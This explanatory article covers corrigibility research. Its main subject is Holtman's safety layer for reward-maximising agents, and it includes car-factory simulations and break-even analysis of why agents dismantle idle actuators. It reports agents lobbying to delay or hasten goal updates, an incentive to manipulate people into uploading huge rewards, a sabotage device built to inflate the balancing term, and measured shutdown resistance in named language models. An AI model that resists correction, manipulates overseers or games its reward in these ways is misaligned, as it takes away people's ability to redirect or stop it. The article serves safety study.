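# Why reward-maximising agents may dismantle actuators they do not currently need, and how to prevent it

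## Agents whose goals can be replaced while they run

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Its actuators are the devices or channels through which it affects the world, such as a robot arm, an assembly line or a software tool. Designers often write the goal as a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each change in the world, and build the agent to collect as much reward as it can. Such an agent has no reason to look after an actuator that does not help it earn reward. It may let the actuator decay, or take it apart for materials, space or energy, without losing any reward under its present goal. This becomes a problem when people later give the agent another goal or order it to shut down safely, and the equipment it needs no longer exists.

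In *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, Koen Holtman (2020) called this failure over-specialisation. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical system that matches or exceeds people in general problem solving. A less advanced agent can fail in the same way if it maximises a reward that people may want to change while it is running.

### Reward, discounting and value

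Holtman works with a standard mathematical model, the Markov decision process. Time runs in steps. At each step the world is in some state s, the agent picks an action a, and the world moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). The reward function R(s, s′) scores that move. The agent chooses its actions to maximise the expected total

R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + γ³R₃ + …

where R₀ is the reward at the present step, R₁ the reward at the next, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ once more. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 in each of three steps comes to 10 + 9 + 8.1 = 27.1. A reward of 10 at every step for ever comes to 10 / (1 − 0.9) = 100, so even an endless future has a finite worth.

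The value of a state is the expected discounted total for an agent that starts there and acts optimally:

V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × (R(s, s′) + γV(s′))

For each action, the formula adds the reward for reaching each possible next state to the discounted value of that state, weights each result by its probability, and sums them. The value of s is the highest of these sums. Because V appears on both sides of the formula, the value of s depends on the rewards at all later steps.

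Value always depends on the reward function. The same factory in the same condition has a different value for an agent rewarded for making petrol cars than for one rewarded for making electric cars. Scrapping a machine lowers the factory's value only under reward functions for which the machine could have been useful.

### Why people replace a reward function, and why an agent may resist

Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, gives three reasons for changing an agent's goal. The designers may have specified it wrongly, as when training for user approval made language models sycophantic. The agent may have learned a well-specified goal incorrectly, or may misapply it in situations unlike its training. Finally, people may come to want something else, perhaps because of information the AI itself gave them.

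Goals are hard to specify correctly because an optimiser exploits whatever the wording leaves open. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment that used a genetic algorithm to evolve an oscillator. One of the solutions turned the tracks of a circuit board into a radio, which picked up oscillating signals from nearby computers. Holtman calls such gaps loopholes and wants people to be able to close them as they are discovered. He adds that people may not survive the discovery of some loopholes, so the first version still needs to be specified carefully even if it can be corrected later.

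An agent judges a replacement goal by the goal it has now. Suppose it maximises U and its programmers want it to maximise U* instead. After the change it will work towards U*, which will usually leave the world with less of what U rewards. The agent therefore has a reason to prevent the change if it can do so at little loss to U. As Soares and colleagues point out, this holds even if the agent understands that its programmers meant U* all along. Shutdown raises the same problem. Hudson notes that one can regard a shutdown as a change of goal, and a change of goal as shutting down one agent and putting another in its place.

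An agent can also have an incentive to cause its goals to be replaced. Soares and colleagues prove this in a small model where the agent acts once, observes whether its programmers have pressed a shutdown button, and acts again. The agent will give up some payoff to prevent the press if the payoff for shutting down on command is too low, or to cause the press if it is too high, possibly by doing deliberate harm until the programmers intervene.

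An agent is corrigible if it does not resist authorised attempts to correct, redirect or shut it down. The 2015 definition also requires the agent not to manipulate or deceive its programmers, to repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and to preserve the programmers' ability to correct it as it builds new subsystems. Nayebi (2026) presents corrigibility as a more "universally neutral" target than human values, since designers need not write down all of human value first. None of these requirements mentions the agent's ordinary production equipment, so an agent could accept a new goal at once but have already dismantled the equipment it needs to pursue it.

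Researchers disagree about how far the argument for resistance applies to real systems. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that an agent may have several goals, including respect for human preferences, and that we cannot infer how it will act without knowing how it weighs them. Thorstad also finds the experimental evidence thin. In the most comprehensive test he discusses, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen leading models a series of mathematics problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. Three 2025 models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When instructed to comply, the two OpenAI models resisted 2% of the time or less, but Grok 4 still resisted 72% of the time. When a team at DeepMind told three leading models how to let the shutdown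 go ahead, the resistance disappeared.

Thorstad mainly targets the use of shutdown resistance in arguments for existential catastrophe, and his objection has force against anyone who infers the behaviour of deployed models directly from the mathematics. It does not affect the mathematics itself, because Holtman's agents are built to maximise a single reward function and the incentive follows from the numbers in that function.

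### The input terminal and the two reward functions

Holtman's design gives the agent an input terminal through which authorised people can upload a new reward function while the agent runs. This function, called the payload reward function, sets out what the agent should currently pursue. Holtman also imagines an easier-to-use terminal that accepts spoken orders, such as "Fetch me some coffee", instead of code.

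The agent does not maximise the payload directly. It maximises a container reward function, which is a fixed part of its core and which Holtman intends to stay the same for the agent's whole life. At each step the container reads the current payload from the terminal and works out the reward. In its plainest form it is just

reward for the step = i(x, x′)

where i is the current payload and x and x′ describe the rest of the world before and after the step. That "rest" covers the people, the terminal as a physical object, and the agent's own sensors and actuators. The terminal also sends a copy of the payload from the previous step, so that the container can register a change.

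This division lets an agent protect its reward function and still accept new goals. Holtman's earlier paper, *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2020; first version 2019), examined the tendency of advanced agents to protect whatever function they maximise. His agents protect the fixed outer function and leave the inner one open to correction.

The division does not remove the incentive to manipulate people, and it adds a new one. The container gives the agent whatever reward the payload specifies, so the agent could gain a great deal by getting someone to upload a payload with an enormous or even infinite reward for every step. Designers could penalise manipulation, but Holtman expects an agent with so much to gain to find loopholes in the penalties. Soares and colleagues had raised a similar objection: a penalty for deception leads the agent to look for ways to mislead people that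 the penalty does not cover, and they regard a system that runs such a search as faulty even if the search fails. Holtman therefore adds a correction called the balancing term to the container. It makes the agent expect the same total reward whether or not the payload changes.

### The car factory

Holtman tests the design in a simulated factory that the agent runs for 25 time steps. In each step, the agent can build ten petrol or ten electric cars. It starts with a payload that favours petrol cars. Later, the simulated people become worried about global warming and upload a payload that penalises every new petrol car.

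| Payload in force | Reward per petrol car | Reward per electric car | Best the agent can do in one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 2 | 1 | 10 petrol cars, earning 20 |
| After the update | −2 | 1 | 10 electric cars, earning 10 |

Without lobbying, the people make the update just after the agent's sixth action. The agent can also build nine petrol cars and spend the remaining resources on lobbying, which postpones the update by L steps. L is the agent's lobbying power, which Holtman varies between simulations.

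He first runs a baseline agent, whose container lacks the balancing term. With L = 1 and γ = 0.9, the discount factor in the earlier paper's simulations, an agent that lobbies at the sixth step builds one fewer petrol car and loses 2. The old payload then stays in force for the seventh step, where the agent earns 20 instead of 10. The extra 10 comes one step later, so it counts as 9. Lobbying gains the agent 7 on balance, so a reward maximiser lobbies.

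The simulations support this. With L = 0.2, the baseline agent lobbies once and delays the update by one step. With L = 2, it lobbies at every second step from the sixth onward, and the people never make the update. With L = 5, the agent is more persuasive, so it prevents the update by lobbying only one step in five and gives up fewer cars to keep its old goal.

Holtman's earlier version of the factory has a "stop petrol car production" button in place of the terminal. The agent's incentive to lobby comes from the difference between the most it can earn per step before and after the button is pressed. Holtman varied the reward for an electric car after the press. At 1.5 or below, the agent lobbied to delay the press. At 2, the best step after the press earned 20, the same as before it, and the agent did not lobby. At 2.5 and above, the agent lobbied to have the button pressed sooner.

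The factory also meets the conditions for over-specialisation. Before the update, building electric cars is always the worse choice, so the equipment for them stands idle. After the update, that equipment is the only source of positive reward. If it still works, the agent can build ten electric cars per step forever, for a discounted return of 100 at γ = 0.9, but if it is gone, the agent's best option is to do nothing, for a return of 0. The first payload counts only new cars, not the state of the machines, so losing the equipment would not reduce the agent's reward before the update.

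### Safety layers and the four remaining concerns

Holtman presents the terminal and its container function as a safety layer, an idea from industries where a single failure can kill people. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers defines an independent protection layer as a device, system or action that can stop a chain of events before it does harm, regardless of what started the chain or what the other layers do. For example, a relief valve on a pressure tank should open even if the control software has crashed. Similarly, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Defense in depth* calls for several independent and redundant layers in reactors, so that operators never rely on one alone, however robust. Holtman likewise wants subsystems that fail in different ways and together reduce the risk.

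By that standard a replaceable goal guards against a bad reward function, and only against that. In section 5 of the 2020 paper, having set out what he can prove about the layer, Holtman turns to what it leaves open. From a larger number of concerns in the literature on stop buttons he picks out four:

1. The agent might take the stop button or input terminal apart for spare parts.
2. It might create autonomous sub-agents that have no stop button.
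3. Someone might attack, bribe or blackmail the agent, which might then fail to protect the stop button's function.
4. The agent might over-specialise and disassemble all actuators that the current payload reward function does not need.

For the fourth, Holtman refers to his own earlier paper. He said there that he would discuss the "possible dismantling of actuators", but the loss he simulated came from neglect, as the agent would not give up a single car to keep its electric-car production from failing. He also proposed adding a requirement for corrigibility, that the agent should have an incentive to maintain the sensors and actuators it needs for its shutdown behaviour to be even minimally successful.

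Over-specialisation is a problem for a layered design because it can happen even when the terminal works perfectly. People upload the new payload and the agent accepts it, but the factory still cannot build electric cars because the agent has dismantled the equipment for making them. If the equipment for a safe shutdown is also idle in normal production, the agent has the same incentive to dismantle it, which threatens a second layer.

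Holtman writes that further safety layers can robustly lower the risk of some of these four failures, but that such layers remain "much more intractable" for others. He does not say in that passage which failures belong to which group, but later in the paper he proposes countering over-specialisation with a penalty in the payload for losing the ability to serve other goals.

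## Working out whether dismantling an unused actuator pays

An agent that maximises one reward will dismantle an unused actuator if it expects to earn more reward without it. Designers can estimate whether it will if they know how much reward the agent gives up to do the work, how much dismantling adds to later rewards, how long the agent expects to benefit and how heavily it discounts future rewards.

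### Neglect, dismantling and conversion

The simplest way to lose an actuator is neglect. The agent stops maintaining it and it eventually wears out, as in Holtman's simulations of the electric-car equipment. Dismantling is deliberate work that takes time and energy, and the agent may have to pause production to do it. The agent can also convert the actuator to serve its current goal, for example by refitting the electric line to build petrol cars. A converted line still exists and works, so an inspector who only counts machines would miss the loss.

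An agent can neglect a machine only if it is responsible for the machine's upkeep, and can dismantle or convert one only if its available actions include doing so. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), a post from a Utrecht University project, objects more generally that an algorithm's goals have meaning only within the search space its designers defined, so a chess program with more computing power would not start looking for ways to win away from the board.

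That is right for a program that can only output chess moves. But a factory agent with general-purpose robot arms can remove a motor with the same kinds of commands it uses to fit one, so its search space already includes dismantling. In Holtman's 2019 model, this space is as wide as possible, because the set of actions contains every command sequence that the agent could send to any actuator that might exist. A reviewer should therefore start with what the actuators can physically do, regardless of what the designers intended.

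### What the agent gains

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro described the general motive in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), twelve years before Holtman's first paper. He lists four resources that all physical and computational work requires: space, time, matter and free energy, which is energy that can do useful work. An idle production line occupies floor space, takes up the time of whoever maintains it, contains motors and steel, and may draw standby power. Holtman's concern that an agent might take its input terminal apart for spare parts applies equally to an idle machine.

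According to Omohundro's "resource balance principle", if a little more of a resource would add more to an agent's expected total in one part of a system than in another, the agent gains by moving some of it to the first part. For example, if extra space in a human body would do more good for the heart than for the lungs, the body's designer should enlarge the heart and shrink the lungs until the two contribute equally at the margin. Omohundro also applies the principle to memory. A record of an experience that will never recur cannot improve any future decision, so the agent will compress it, merge it with others or forget it. Under the first payload, the electric line likewise contributes nothing at the margin, so an agent following the principle would move everything that line holds to the petrol line.

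In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) describes several tendencies of advanced systems, which he calls drives, and expects them to be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. He adds that a system may alter its own physical structure, and that such changes can bring huge benefits because they last for ever. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) compares the one-time cost of an improvement with its benefits over the system's lifetime, and concludes that the agent should make the improvement as soon as possible. The test below centres on this comparison.

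Omohundro does not discuss what happens when people want to use the system for something else. His standard example, a robot built to win chess games, would resist any attempt to make it play checkers too, so the question of whether it could still play checkers hardly arises. He also expects agents to protect themselves against damage and loss of resources. But the robot protects its resources because they help it win at chess, so it has no reason to protect idle equipment that does not help it win.

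### The break-even condition

Let c be the one-off cost of dismantling, measured in reward lost at the present step, and let g be the extra reward that the agent then earns at every later step. The first gain comes one step later and counts as gγ, the next as gγ², and so on. The discounted gains add up to

gγ + gγ² + gγ³ + … = g × γ / (1 − γ)

Dismantling pays when this sum exceeds the cost:

g × γ / (1 − γ) > c

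The smallest gain that covers the cost is therefore c × (1 − γ) / γ per step. If only n later steps remain, the gains add up to less, and the condition becomes

g × γ × (1 − γⁿ) / (1 − γ) > c

The same test applies to conversion, where c is the cost of refitting and g is the extra output from the refitted line. Neglect has no upfront cost, so any saving in upkeep is enough to justify it, however short the horizon. An agent may therefore let a machine decay even when dismantling it would not be worthwhile. If more than one option passes the test, a maximiser picks the one with the largest surplus.

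The condition assumes that the agent expects its current payload to stay in force. An agent that expects its goal to change would also have to count what it would lose after the change by having dismantled the actuator.

In one of Holtman's 2019 experiments, the agent faced the same choice between reward now and more reward later. At the third time step, it could stop petrol production for one step to improve the assembly line, which could then build C electric cars per step instead of ten. Each electric car earns 1, and the agent was already earning 20 per step from petrol cars, so upgrading meant giving up 20 once to earn C per step afterwards. With γ = 0.9, the later gain must be at least 2.22 per step to make up for losing 20, so the agent should upgrade once C is above roughly 22. In the simulation, it declined at C = 15 and C = 20 and upgraded at 25, 30 and 35. These results fit the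 condition, but the values of C are too far apart to test it closely.

The agent decides based on the gain it expects, which may differ from the gain it gets. Holtman remarks that his agents, which add up rewards weighted by probability, would bet the whole factory on a 25.0001% chance of quadrupling production. He also warns that an agent with an imperfect model of the world will favour actions whose benefits exist only as errors in the model, unless it discounts uncertain predictions. An agent that has never taken a machine apart may well predict the results poorly, and could scrap a working production line for savings that never come.

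### An illustration with the car factory

This example is based on Holtman's factory, but the figures do not come from his simulations. Suppose the electric line is separate from the petrol line. The agent can spend one step dismantling the electric line, and it builds no cars during that step. It then uses the parts and floor space to build twelve petrol cars per step instead of ten, which raises its income from 20 to 24. The discount factor is 0.9, and the first payload is in force.

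If the agent keeps the electric line, it earns 20 at every step, worth

20 / (1 − 0.9) = 200

If it dismantles the line, it earns nothing now and 24 at every later step, worth

0 + 24 × 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 216

Dismantling the line leaves the agent better off by 16, so the agent dismantles it. The condition gives the same answer, since a gain of 4 per step is worth 4 × 9 = 36 and the agent gives up 20 to get it. The agent comes out ahead as long as the gain is more than 2.22 per step, or a little over one extra petrol car. If the work might fail and leave it with no gain, the agent would still dismantle the line provided that the chance of success was above 56%.

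The result depends heavily on the discount factor:

| Discount factor | Worth of keeping the line | Worth of dismantling it | Smallest gain per step that covers the cost | Later steps needed at a gain of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40 | 24 | 20 | never pays |
| 0.8 | 100 | 96 | 5 | never pays |
| 0.9 | 200 | 216 | 2.22 | 8 |
| 0.95 | 400 | 456 | 1.05 | 6 |
| 0.99 | 2,000 | 2,376 | 0.20 | 6 |

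With a gain of 4 and a cost of 20, dismantling becomes worthwhile when the discount factor γ exceeds 5/6, or about 0.83. As γ approaches 1, the smallest worthwhile gain falls towards zero, so a very patient agent would dismantle the line for almost any lasting benefit. In a factory that runs for only 25 steps, an agent with γ = 0.9 would dismantle the line no later than the seventeenth step, because it needs eight more steps to recover the cost.

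The agent would not wait that long. If the factory runs indefinitely, postponing the work by one step reduces the surplus from 16 to 14.4, and a second step reduces it to about 13. Unless the work is getting easier or the benefit is growing, the agent does best to start at once. It could therefore dismantle the line long before anyone thinks of changing the payload.

Removing one part of a line may increase the agent's reward even when scrapping the whole line would not. Suppose that taking one motor loses the agent a single petrol car, worth 2 in reward, but adds 0.5 in reward at every later step. At γ = 0.9, the discounted gain is 4.5, which exceeds the loss of 2, so the agent takes the motor. Reviewers therefore need to apply the test to components as well as whole machines.

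The surplus of 16 leaves out the 100 that a working electric line would be worth under the second payload.

### What removes the incentive

If the equipment has no salvage value, g is zero and dismantling it cannot increase the agent's reward. The designer has to count every source of gain, including floor space, standby power and saved upkeep. It is hard to guarantee that g is zero with a capable optimiser, which may find uses that nobody foresaw, as happened with the evolved radio. If g is zero and dismantling loses no reward either, the agent is indifferent, and the reward function does not determine whether it dismantles the equipment.

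Disassembly is easier to design for when it reduces the agent's reward. Holtman's experiments with a stop button show that even a small change in reward can determine what an agent does. The agent could press or permanently disable the button at the third step, and Holtman varied how much doing either changed car production in that step. When production fell to 99% of normal, the agent left the button alone. At 100% it was indifferent, and at 101% it always either pressed the button or disabled it. One per cent of a step's output is worth only 0.2 in reward, but this was enough because the balancing term had made the agent indifferent to the button, which was as irrelevant to its reward as an idle actuator is.

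Holtman advises building the agent and the button so that interfering with the button takes substantial physical resources, which the agent would rather use to make cars. Designers could apply this to production equipment by choosing joints and housings that are slow to take apart. Such parts would also slow repairs, and a patient agent would still dismantle the equipment if the gain was large enough.

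A short planning horizon prevents dismantling by excluding the later gains. The learning agent in Holtman's 2020 paper plans a fixed number of steps ahead and gives everything beyond them a value of zero. In the factory example, it would gain from dismantling only if it planned at least nine steps, including the present one. A shorter horizon would save the line, but it would also make the agent pass up ordinary investments with slow returns, and it would not prevent neglect.

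Shared parts protect an actuator for as long as the current goal needs them. In Holtman's original description, the factory has one flexible assembly line that can build either kind of car, and an agent that scrapped it would lose its petrol production too. The protection covers only parts used for both kinds of car, so a station that fits battery packs would still be at risk.

The agent also has a reason to keep an actuator that its current goal may need later. Suppose the petrol line breaks down at random for single steps, and the electric line can fill in and earn 10. Scrapping the electric line still adds 4 in each normal step, but now loses 10 in each step with a breakdown. If breakdowns affect more than about 13% of steps, the average gain falls below 2.22 and the agent keeps the electric line as a reserve. Holtman similarly expects an agent that is unsure which sub-goals it will pursue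 to build sub-agents that it can easily stop and redirect. But these are sub-goals of the current payload, so the agent would not keep equipment for this reason if only a different payload could need it.

### Why keeping options open may not protect the actuator

People often say that a capable agent would keep its options open. Energy, money and working machinery are useful for almost any goal, so the agent should be reluctant to destroy them. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith et al., 2019) formalises this intuition for Markov decision processes.

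They define the power of a state as the average value that an agent could achieve from it across many reward functions, after leaving out the reward for the state it is already in and rescaling the result:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ) / γ × average over R of (V_R(s) − R(s))

Suppose each state has a random reward between 0 and 1, and the agent will eventually settle in one state for good. If only one state is available, its expected reward is 1/2. Adding a second state raises this to 2/3, because the second is sometimes better and the agent can then choose it.

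Turner and colleagues then ask what optimal agents tend to do. In their main example, an agent can go left or right, and the region on the right contains a copy of the region on the left plus further options. If a reward function makes going left strictly better, swapping the rewards between the matching states makes going right strictly better, so every reward function that favours the left has a partner that favours the right. The researchers prove that, among all the ways of distributing the same rewards among the states, at least as many favour the right as favour the left. This is what they mean when they say that "most" reward functions make it optimal to keep options open.

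"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" proves that, for agents that maximise their average reward over an endless future, optimal behaviour tends to lead towards larger sets of possible final states. Such agents tend to avoid being shut down, because an agent that is off cannot reach any other state. The paper also suggests that a robot crossing a room would tend not to break a vase immediately, because that would reduce its options. For the same reason, one might expect the robot to leave an unused machine intact.

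The theorems do not support that conclusion for an agent with a known reward. In the same example, Turner and colleagues consider a reward of 1 for one particular state on the left and 0 for all others. An agent with this reward always goes left, however many options lie to the right. The theorem still holds, because most redistributions of that reward favour the right, but the agent does not maximise any of them.

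The argument applies loosely to the factory. Swapping the petrol-car and electric-car rewards in the first payload makes the electric line the one to keep, so in a count across reward functions, the swapped payload offsets the original. But the agent has only the original payload, under which the electric line is never the better choice. A second option raises the average from 1/2 to 2/3 because it might turn out better, and the agent already knows that the electric line will not.

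Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they chose to count every redistribution equally, and that some are more likely than others in practice because designers usually try to specify a good reward. The theorems give a reviewer who knows nothing about an agent's reward a reason to expect that the agent will keep its options. The break-even calculation is a better guide if the reviewer can read the payload.

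The theorems give good reason to expect an agent to preserve options that are useful under nearly every reward function, such as having power and being switched on. A production line that can only build electric cars is useful under far fewer reward functions. Dismantling it may even give the agent more options, if the steel, energy and floor space can serve many purposes and the machine only one. Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient agents will tend to seek power by accumulating resources, at the expense of other agents in the same environment. Such an agent might well treat an idle machine as a store of material.

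It is uncertain how well this describes trained systems. The original theorems concern optimal behaviour. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends the theory to learned policies, the behaviour a system acquires in training. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports a related result by Turner and Tadepalli for a broad class of decision-makers whose objective can be switched among many goals. It also stresses that the original theorem covers most reward functions under symmetry assumptions, and notes Turner's own argument that trained policies do not optimise reward. The break-even condition describes what a maximiser of the payload would do. If Turner is right, a trained agent might keep a machine that a maximiser would scrap, or scrap one that a maximiser would keep.

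The people at the input terminal of one of Holtman's reward-maximising agents may want petrol cars today, electric cars next year and something else after that. The idle line has option value for them because they may want to change the agent's reward function later. The agent has only one payload reward function at a time, so it doesn't count that option value unless its own expected total reward depends on the payloads that may follow.

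## Why making an agent accept new goals can make it neglect other abilities

An agent that expects people to replace its payload has a reason to maintain equipment that only the next payload will use, because its later rewards will depend on that equipment. Holtman's baseline agent has this reason, but it also lobbies against the replacement. The balancing term stops the lobbying by giving the agent the same expected total reward whichever payload people upload. The agent then loses no expected reward if it is poorly equipped for the next payload, so it also stops maintaining the equipment.

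### What the balancing term pays

In a step where the payload has just changed, the container reward function awards

i(x, x′) + V_old(s) − V_new(s)

where i is the new payload and s is the state of the world at the start of that step. V_old(s) is the value of s to an agent that will pursue the old payload for ever, and V_new(s) is its value to an agent that will pursue the new one for ever. The balancing term is the difference between these two values.

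Adding V_old(s) compensates the agent for the reward it would have earned if the payload had not changed. Subtracting V_new(s) cancels the reward it is about to earn under the new payload. Without the subtraction, the agent would collect both amounts, so it would gain by getting people to change the payload.

In the car factory at γ = 0.9, building petrol cars forever is worth 200 under the old payload, and building electric cars forever is worth 100 under the new one. When the update arrives, the balancing term gives the agent 200 − 100 = 100. The agent then earns another 100 by building electric cars, so its total is 200, the same as it would have had without the update.

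Delaying the update gained the baseline agent 7, but the agent with the balancing term gains nothing from a delay, because it expects 200 from the seventh step onward whether the update comes then or later. If this agent lobbies, it only loses the 2 it would have earned from the tenth petrol car.

The payment also doesn't affect how the agent behaves after the update. Both values depend on the agent's current state and not on what it does next, so it receives the same payment whichever action it picks and does best by following the new payload. In Holtman's simulations, the agent never lobbied, even though its lobbying power was varied from 0 to 5. It always built petrol cars for six steps, accepted the update and then built electric cars.

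Holtman took the idea from Stuart Armstrong, who in 2015 proposed what researchers now call indifference methods. According to Holtman, Armstrong realised that the agent can calculate the compensation itself when the change happens. Designers could instead try to set the rewards so that the agent earns equally well before and after the change, as in the factory runs where an electric car was worth 2 after the button press. But they would have to find the exact figure before switching the agent on. If people chose it only when they pressed the button, the agent would have a reason to influence their choice.

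The correction's effect depends heavily on the point from which the agent calculates it. Soares and colleagues examined a correction that looks back to the step before the button press. When Holtman simulated a variant of it, the agent lobbied to have the button pressed sooner if its lobbying power was 1 or more. An agent that lobbied just before the press had built nine petrol cars in that step, worth 18 under the old reward function and −18 under the new one, so the correction gave it a bonus of 36. Holtman also let the agent gamble for double production in one step, after building an arm that would press the button if it lost. With the backward-looking corrections, the agent gambled even at a 30% chance of winning, because a loss triggered compensation for the prospects it had before the gamble. With Holtman's own term, which starts from the state after the press, the agent declined whenever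 its chance of winning was below 50%.

### Planning as if the payload were permanent

Holtman proves that the agent with the balancing term always takes the same action as an agent whose current payload can never change. He labels this result S1 and writes it as

π_sl(s) = π_i(s) for every state s

Here π is a policy, the rule an agent uses to pick an action in each state. The left side is the policy of the agent with the safety layer, and the right side is the best policy for maximising the current payload i forever. The result requires the terminal to report correctly which payload was in force one step earlier.

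The proof works backwards from the end of a run. Suppose that, with n steps left, every state is worth to the agent exactly what it would be worth under the payload of the step before. This is trivially true with no steps left, when everything is worth zero. Now go back one step, to a state where the payload is i. In whatever state comes next, the payload of the step before will be i, even if people have meanwhile uploaded something else. The next state s′ is therefore worth V_i(s′) in either case, and the agent picks the action with the highest expected

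i(x, x′) + γV_i(s′)

An agent with i as its permanent payload would maximise the same quantity. The best action is worth V_i(s), and if the payload has just changed, the balancing term adds V_old(s) − V_i(s), for a total of V_old(s). The supposition therefore also holds with n + 1 steps left. Holtman extends the result to an endless future by assuming that rewards are bounded.

The quantity the agent maximises does not include the next payload. Holtman calls the consequence bureaucratic blindness, or more plainly, planning blindness. The agent may have a perfect model of the world and know when people will upload a new payload, but it makes its long-term plans as if they never will. He compares it to a government agency that keeps granting subsidies for solar panels until a new policy takes effect, although its staff know the grants are failing. Companies often plan projects in the same way,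 by declaring the risk of cancellation out of scope. A project team with such a plan puts no resources into lobbying managers to keep the project alive, which helps keep the managers in control.

Holtman warns that the agent's calculations contain an exact prediction of the button press, which affects its actions in some corner cases. Describing the agent as believing that the payload will never change is therefore too simple. In one such case, from his 2020 simulations, people conclude that the factory is faulty and destroy its petrol equipment if it keeps building petrol cars for three steps after the update. The real agent would avoid the attack by switching to electric cars. But V_old describes an agent that ignores the terminal and keeps building petrol cars, so that agent would be attacked. Since a later update also means a later attack, the real agent lobbied for delay when its lobbying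 power was between 0.4 and 0.8. At 1 and above it did not lobby, apparently because a more persuasive agent can wait to lobby until after the update, and by then the real agent has a different payload.

Planning blindness can decide whether an agent dismantles an idle machine. Take the earlier example, where one step spent on dismantling the electric line raises petrol income from 20 to 24 per step, and add an update after the sixth step. The agent cannot lobby. Holtman did not simulate this case, but his formulas give the following results at γ = 0.9:

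| Reward, discounted to the first step | Keep the electric line | Dismantle it in the first step |
|---|---|---|
| Petrol cars before the update | 94 | 88 |
| Electric cars after the update | 53 | 0 |
| **Total for the baseline agent** | **147** | **88** |
| Balancing term at the update | 53 | 128 |
| **Total with the balancing term** | **200** | **216** |

The baseline agent keeps the line because it predicts that it will later build electric cars, but the agent with the balancing term dismantles the line. With the line intact, the term adds 200 − 100 = 100 to the agent's reward at the update. Without the line, it adds 240 − 0 = 240, because petrol production has become more valuable and there is no electric production to subtract. Discounted over six steps, these rewards are worth 53 and 128. The balancing term thus rewards the agent for petrol cars it will never build, without deducting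 anything for the electric cars it can no longer build.

More training would not make the agent take future updates to its payload into account, because it doesn't use predictions of those updates when it chooses what to do. Holtman proves a version of S1 for his learning agent, which builds its own model of the world from experience. The result holds from the moment people switch the agent on, however poor its predictions are. He adds, without proof, that the agent would behave the same way if designers replaced the part of the model that predicts future payloads with a function that always predicts the present one.

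### Neglected and wasted equipment in the simulations

Holtman tested the effect on maintenance in a factory with a lifetime of 25 steps, a discount factor of 0.9 and a lobbying power of 0.6. A physical process would disable electric-car production at step 10 unless the agent stopped it at step 3, which meant building one fewer petrol car. The baseline agent stopped the process, but it also lobbied at almost every other step before the update. The agent with the balancing term neither stopped the process nor lobbied. It built petrol cars for six steps, accepted the update, built electric cars for three steps and then stood idle.

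The agent refused to give up a petrol car worth 2 in reward. Over a lifetime of 25 steps, the breakdown leaves the line idle for 16 steps, in which a working line could have built 160 electric cars. This loss does not reduce the agent's expected total. The coming breakdown lowers the value of the new payload at the update, so the balancing term subtracts less, by exactly the same amount.

In the version of the test in Holtman's 2020 paper, the agent had to interrupt production at step 3 to do the maintenance. The baseline agent, with a lobbying power of 0.2, did the maintenance and lobbied once. The agent with the balancing term again skipped the maintenance and lost the line at step 10. It did the maintenance when Holtman added a penalty to the payload for losing the ability to build electric cars.

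The blindness can also make an agent build too much. Holtman let his agents interrupt production at one particular step to build extra petrol equipment, which raised output from 10 to 16 petrol cars per step. The six extra cars add 12 reward per step, so at γ = 0.9 an agent recovers the 20 it gave up after two more steps. When the offer came at step 6, the agent with the balancing term accepted it, although the update arrived immediately afterwards, so it gave up a step of production for equipment it never used. The baseline agent with a lobbying power of 0.2 accepted the offer at steps 3 to 5 but declined it from step 6 onward, when too little time remained to recover the lost reward before the update.

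A similar problem arises when the agent builds other agents. In another of Holtman's 2019 simulations, the agent could add a second petrol line controlled by a sub-agent. It could choose a sub-agent that obeyed a stop signal or one that ignored it, at the same cost. The baseline agent chose the one it could stop, and sent the signal one step before the button press so that the line would halt in time. The agent with the balancing term was indifferent between the two. If it built the stoppable version, it sent the signal only after the press, so the second line made another ten unwanted petrol cars before halting.

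These simulations cover neglect, wasteful investment and careless construction. None of them, including those in the appendices, lets the agent take apart an idle actuator for materials or space. The argument for expecting an agent to dismantle equipment rests on S1, which holds for any set of available actions, and on the break-even condition. The derivation is sound for a perfect maximiser, but neither paper tests it on a simulated agent. The maintenance runs support one part of it by showing that the agent gives no weight to equipment that only the next payload needs.

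Holtman considers the lost foresight a drawback of corrigibility. An agent that anticipates a correction invests more efficiently, but his safety layer suppresses that behaviour along with the lobbying.

### Virtual self-sabotage

The balancing term can also give the agent a reason for sabotage. Holtman discovered this while trying to prove that his 2019 agent was corrigible. He could complete the proof only by assuming that the world behaves the same way whichever reward function is installed in the agent. He then found that the agent could gain a great deal by making that assumption false.

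In the 2019 design, the agent calculates V_new as if only the new reward function were installed, but the real agent keeps its full container function after the update. Agents with these two functions would act identically, but a device that could read the contents of the agent's computer could distinguish them. Suppose the agent builds such a device and sets it to stop electric-car production if it ever finds the new function without the container. The device never stops production in the real factory, because the container is always there. It does stop production in the agent's calculation of V_new, which lowers V_new and increases the balancing term.

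With the factory's figures, a device that would stop all production reduces V_new from 100 to 0. The agent then receives 200 at the update instead of 100, still builds electric cars worth 100, and ends up with 300 instead of 200. In Holtman's simulations, the agent interrupted car production to build the device whenever it had the chance. It also lobbied for the button to be pressed earlier, because the bonus is worth more the sooner it arrives.

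If the agent wrecked the real electric line, its income after the update and the amount that the balancing term subtracts would fall equally, leaving its total unchanged. An agent with this design therefore has a reason to sabotage the imagined line, but it gains from dismantling the real one only if doing so brings some other benefit, such as spare parts.

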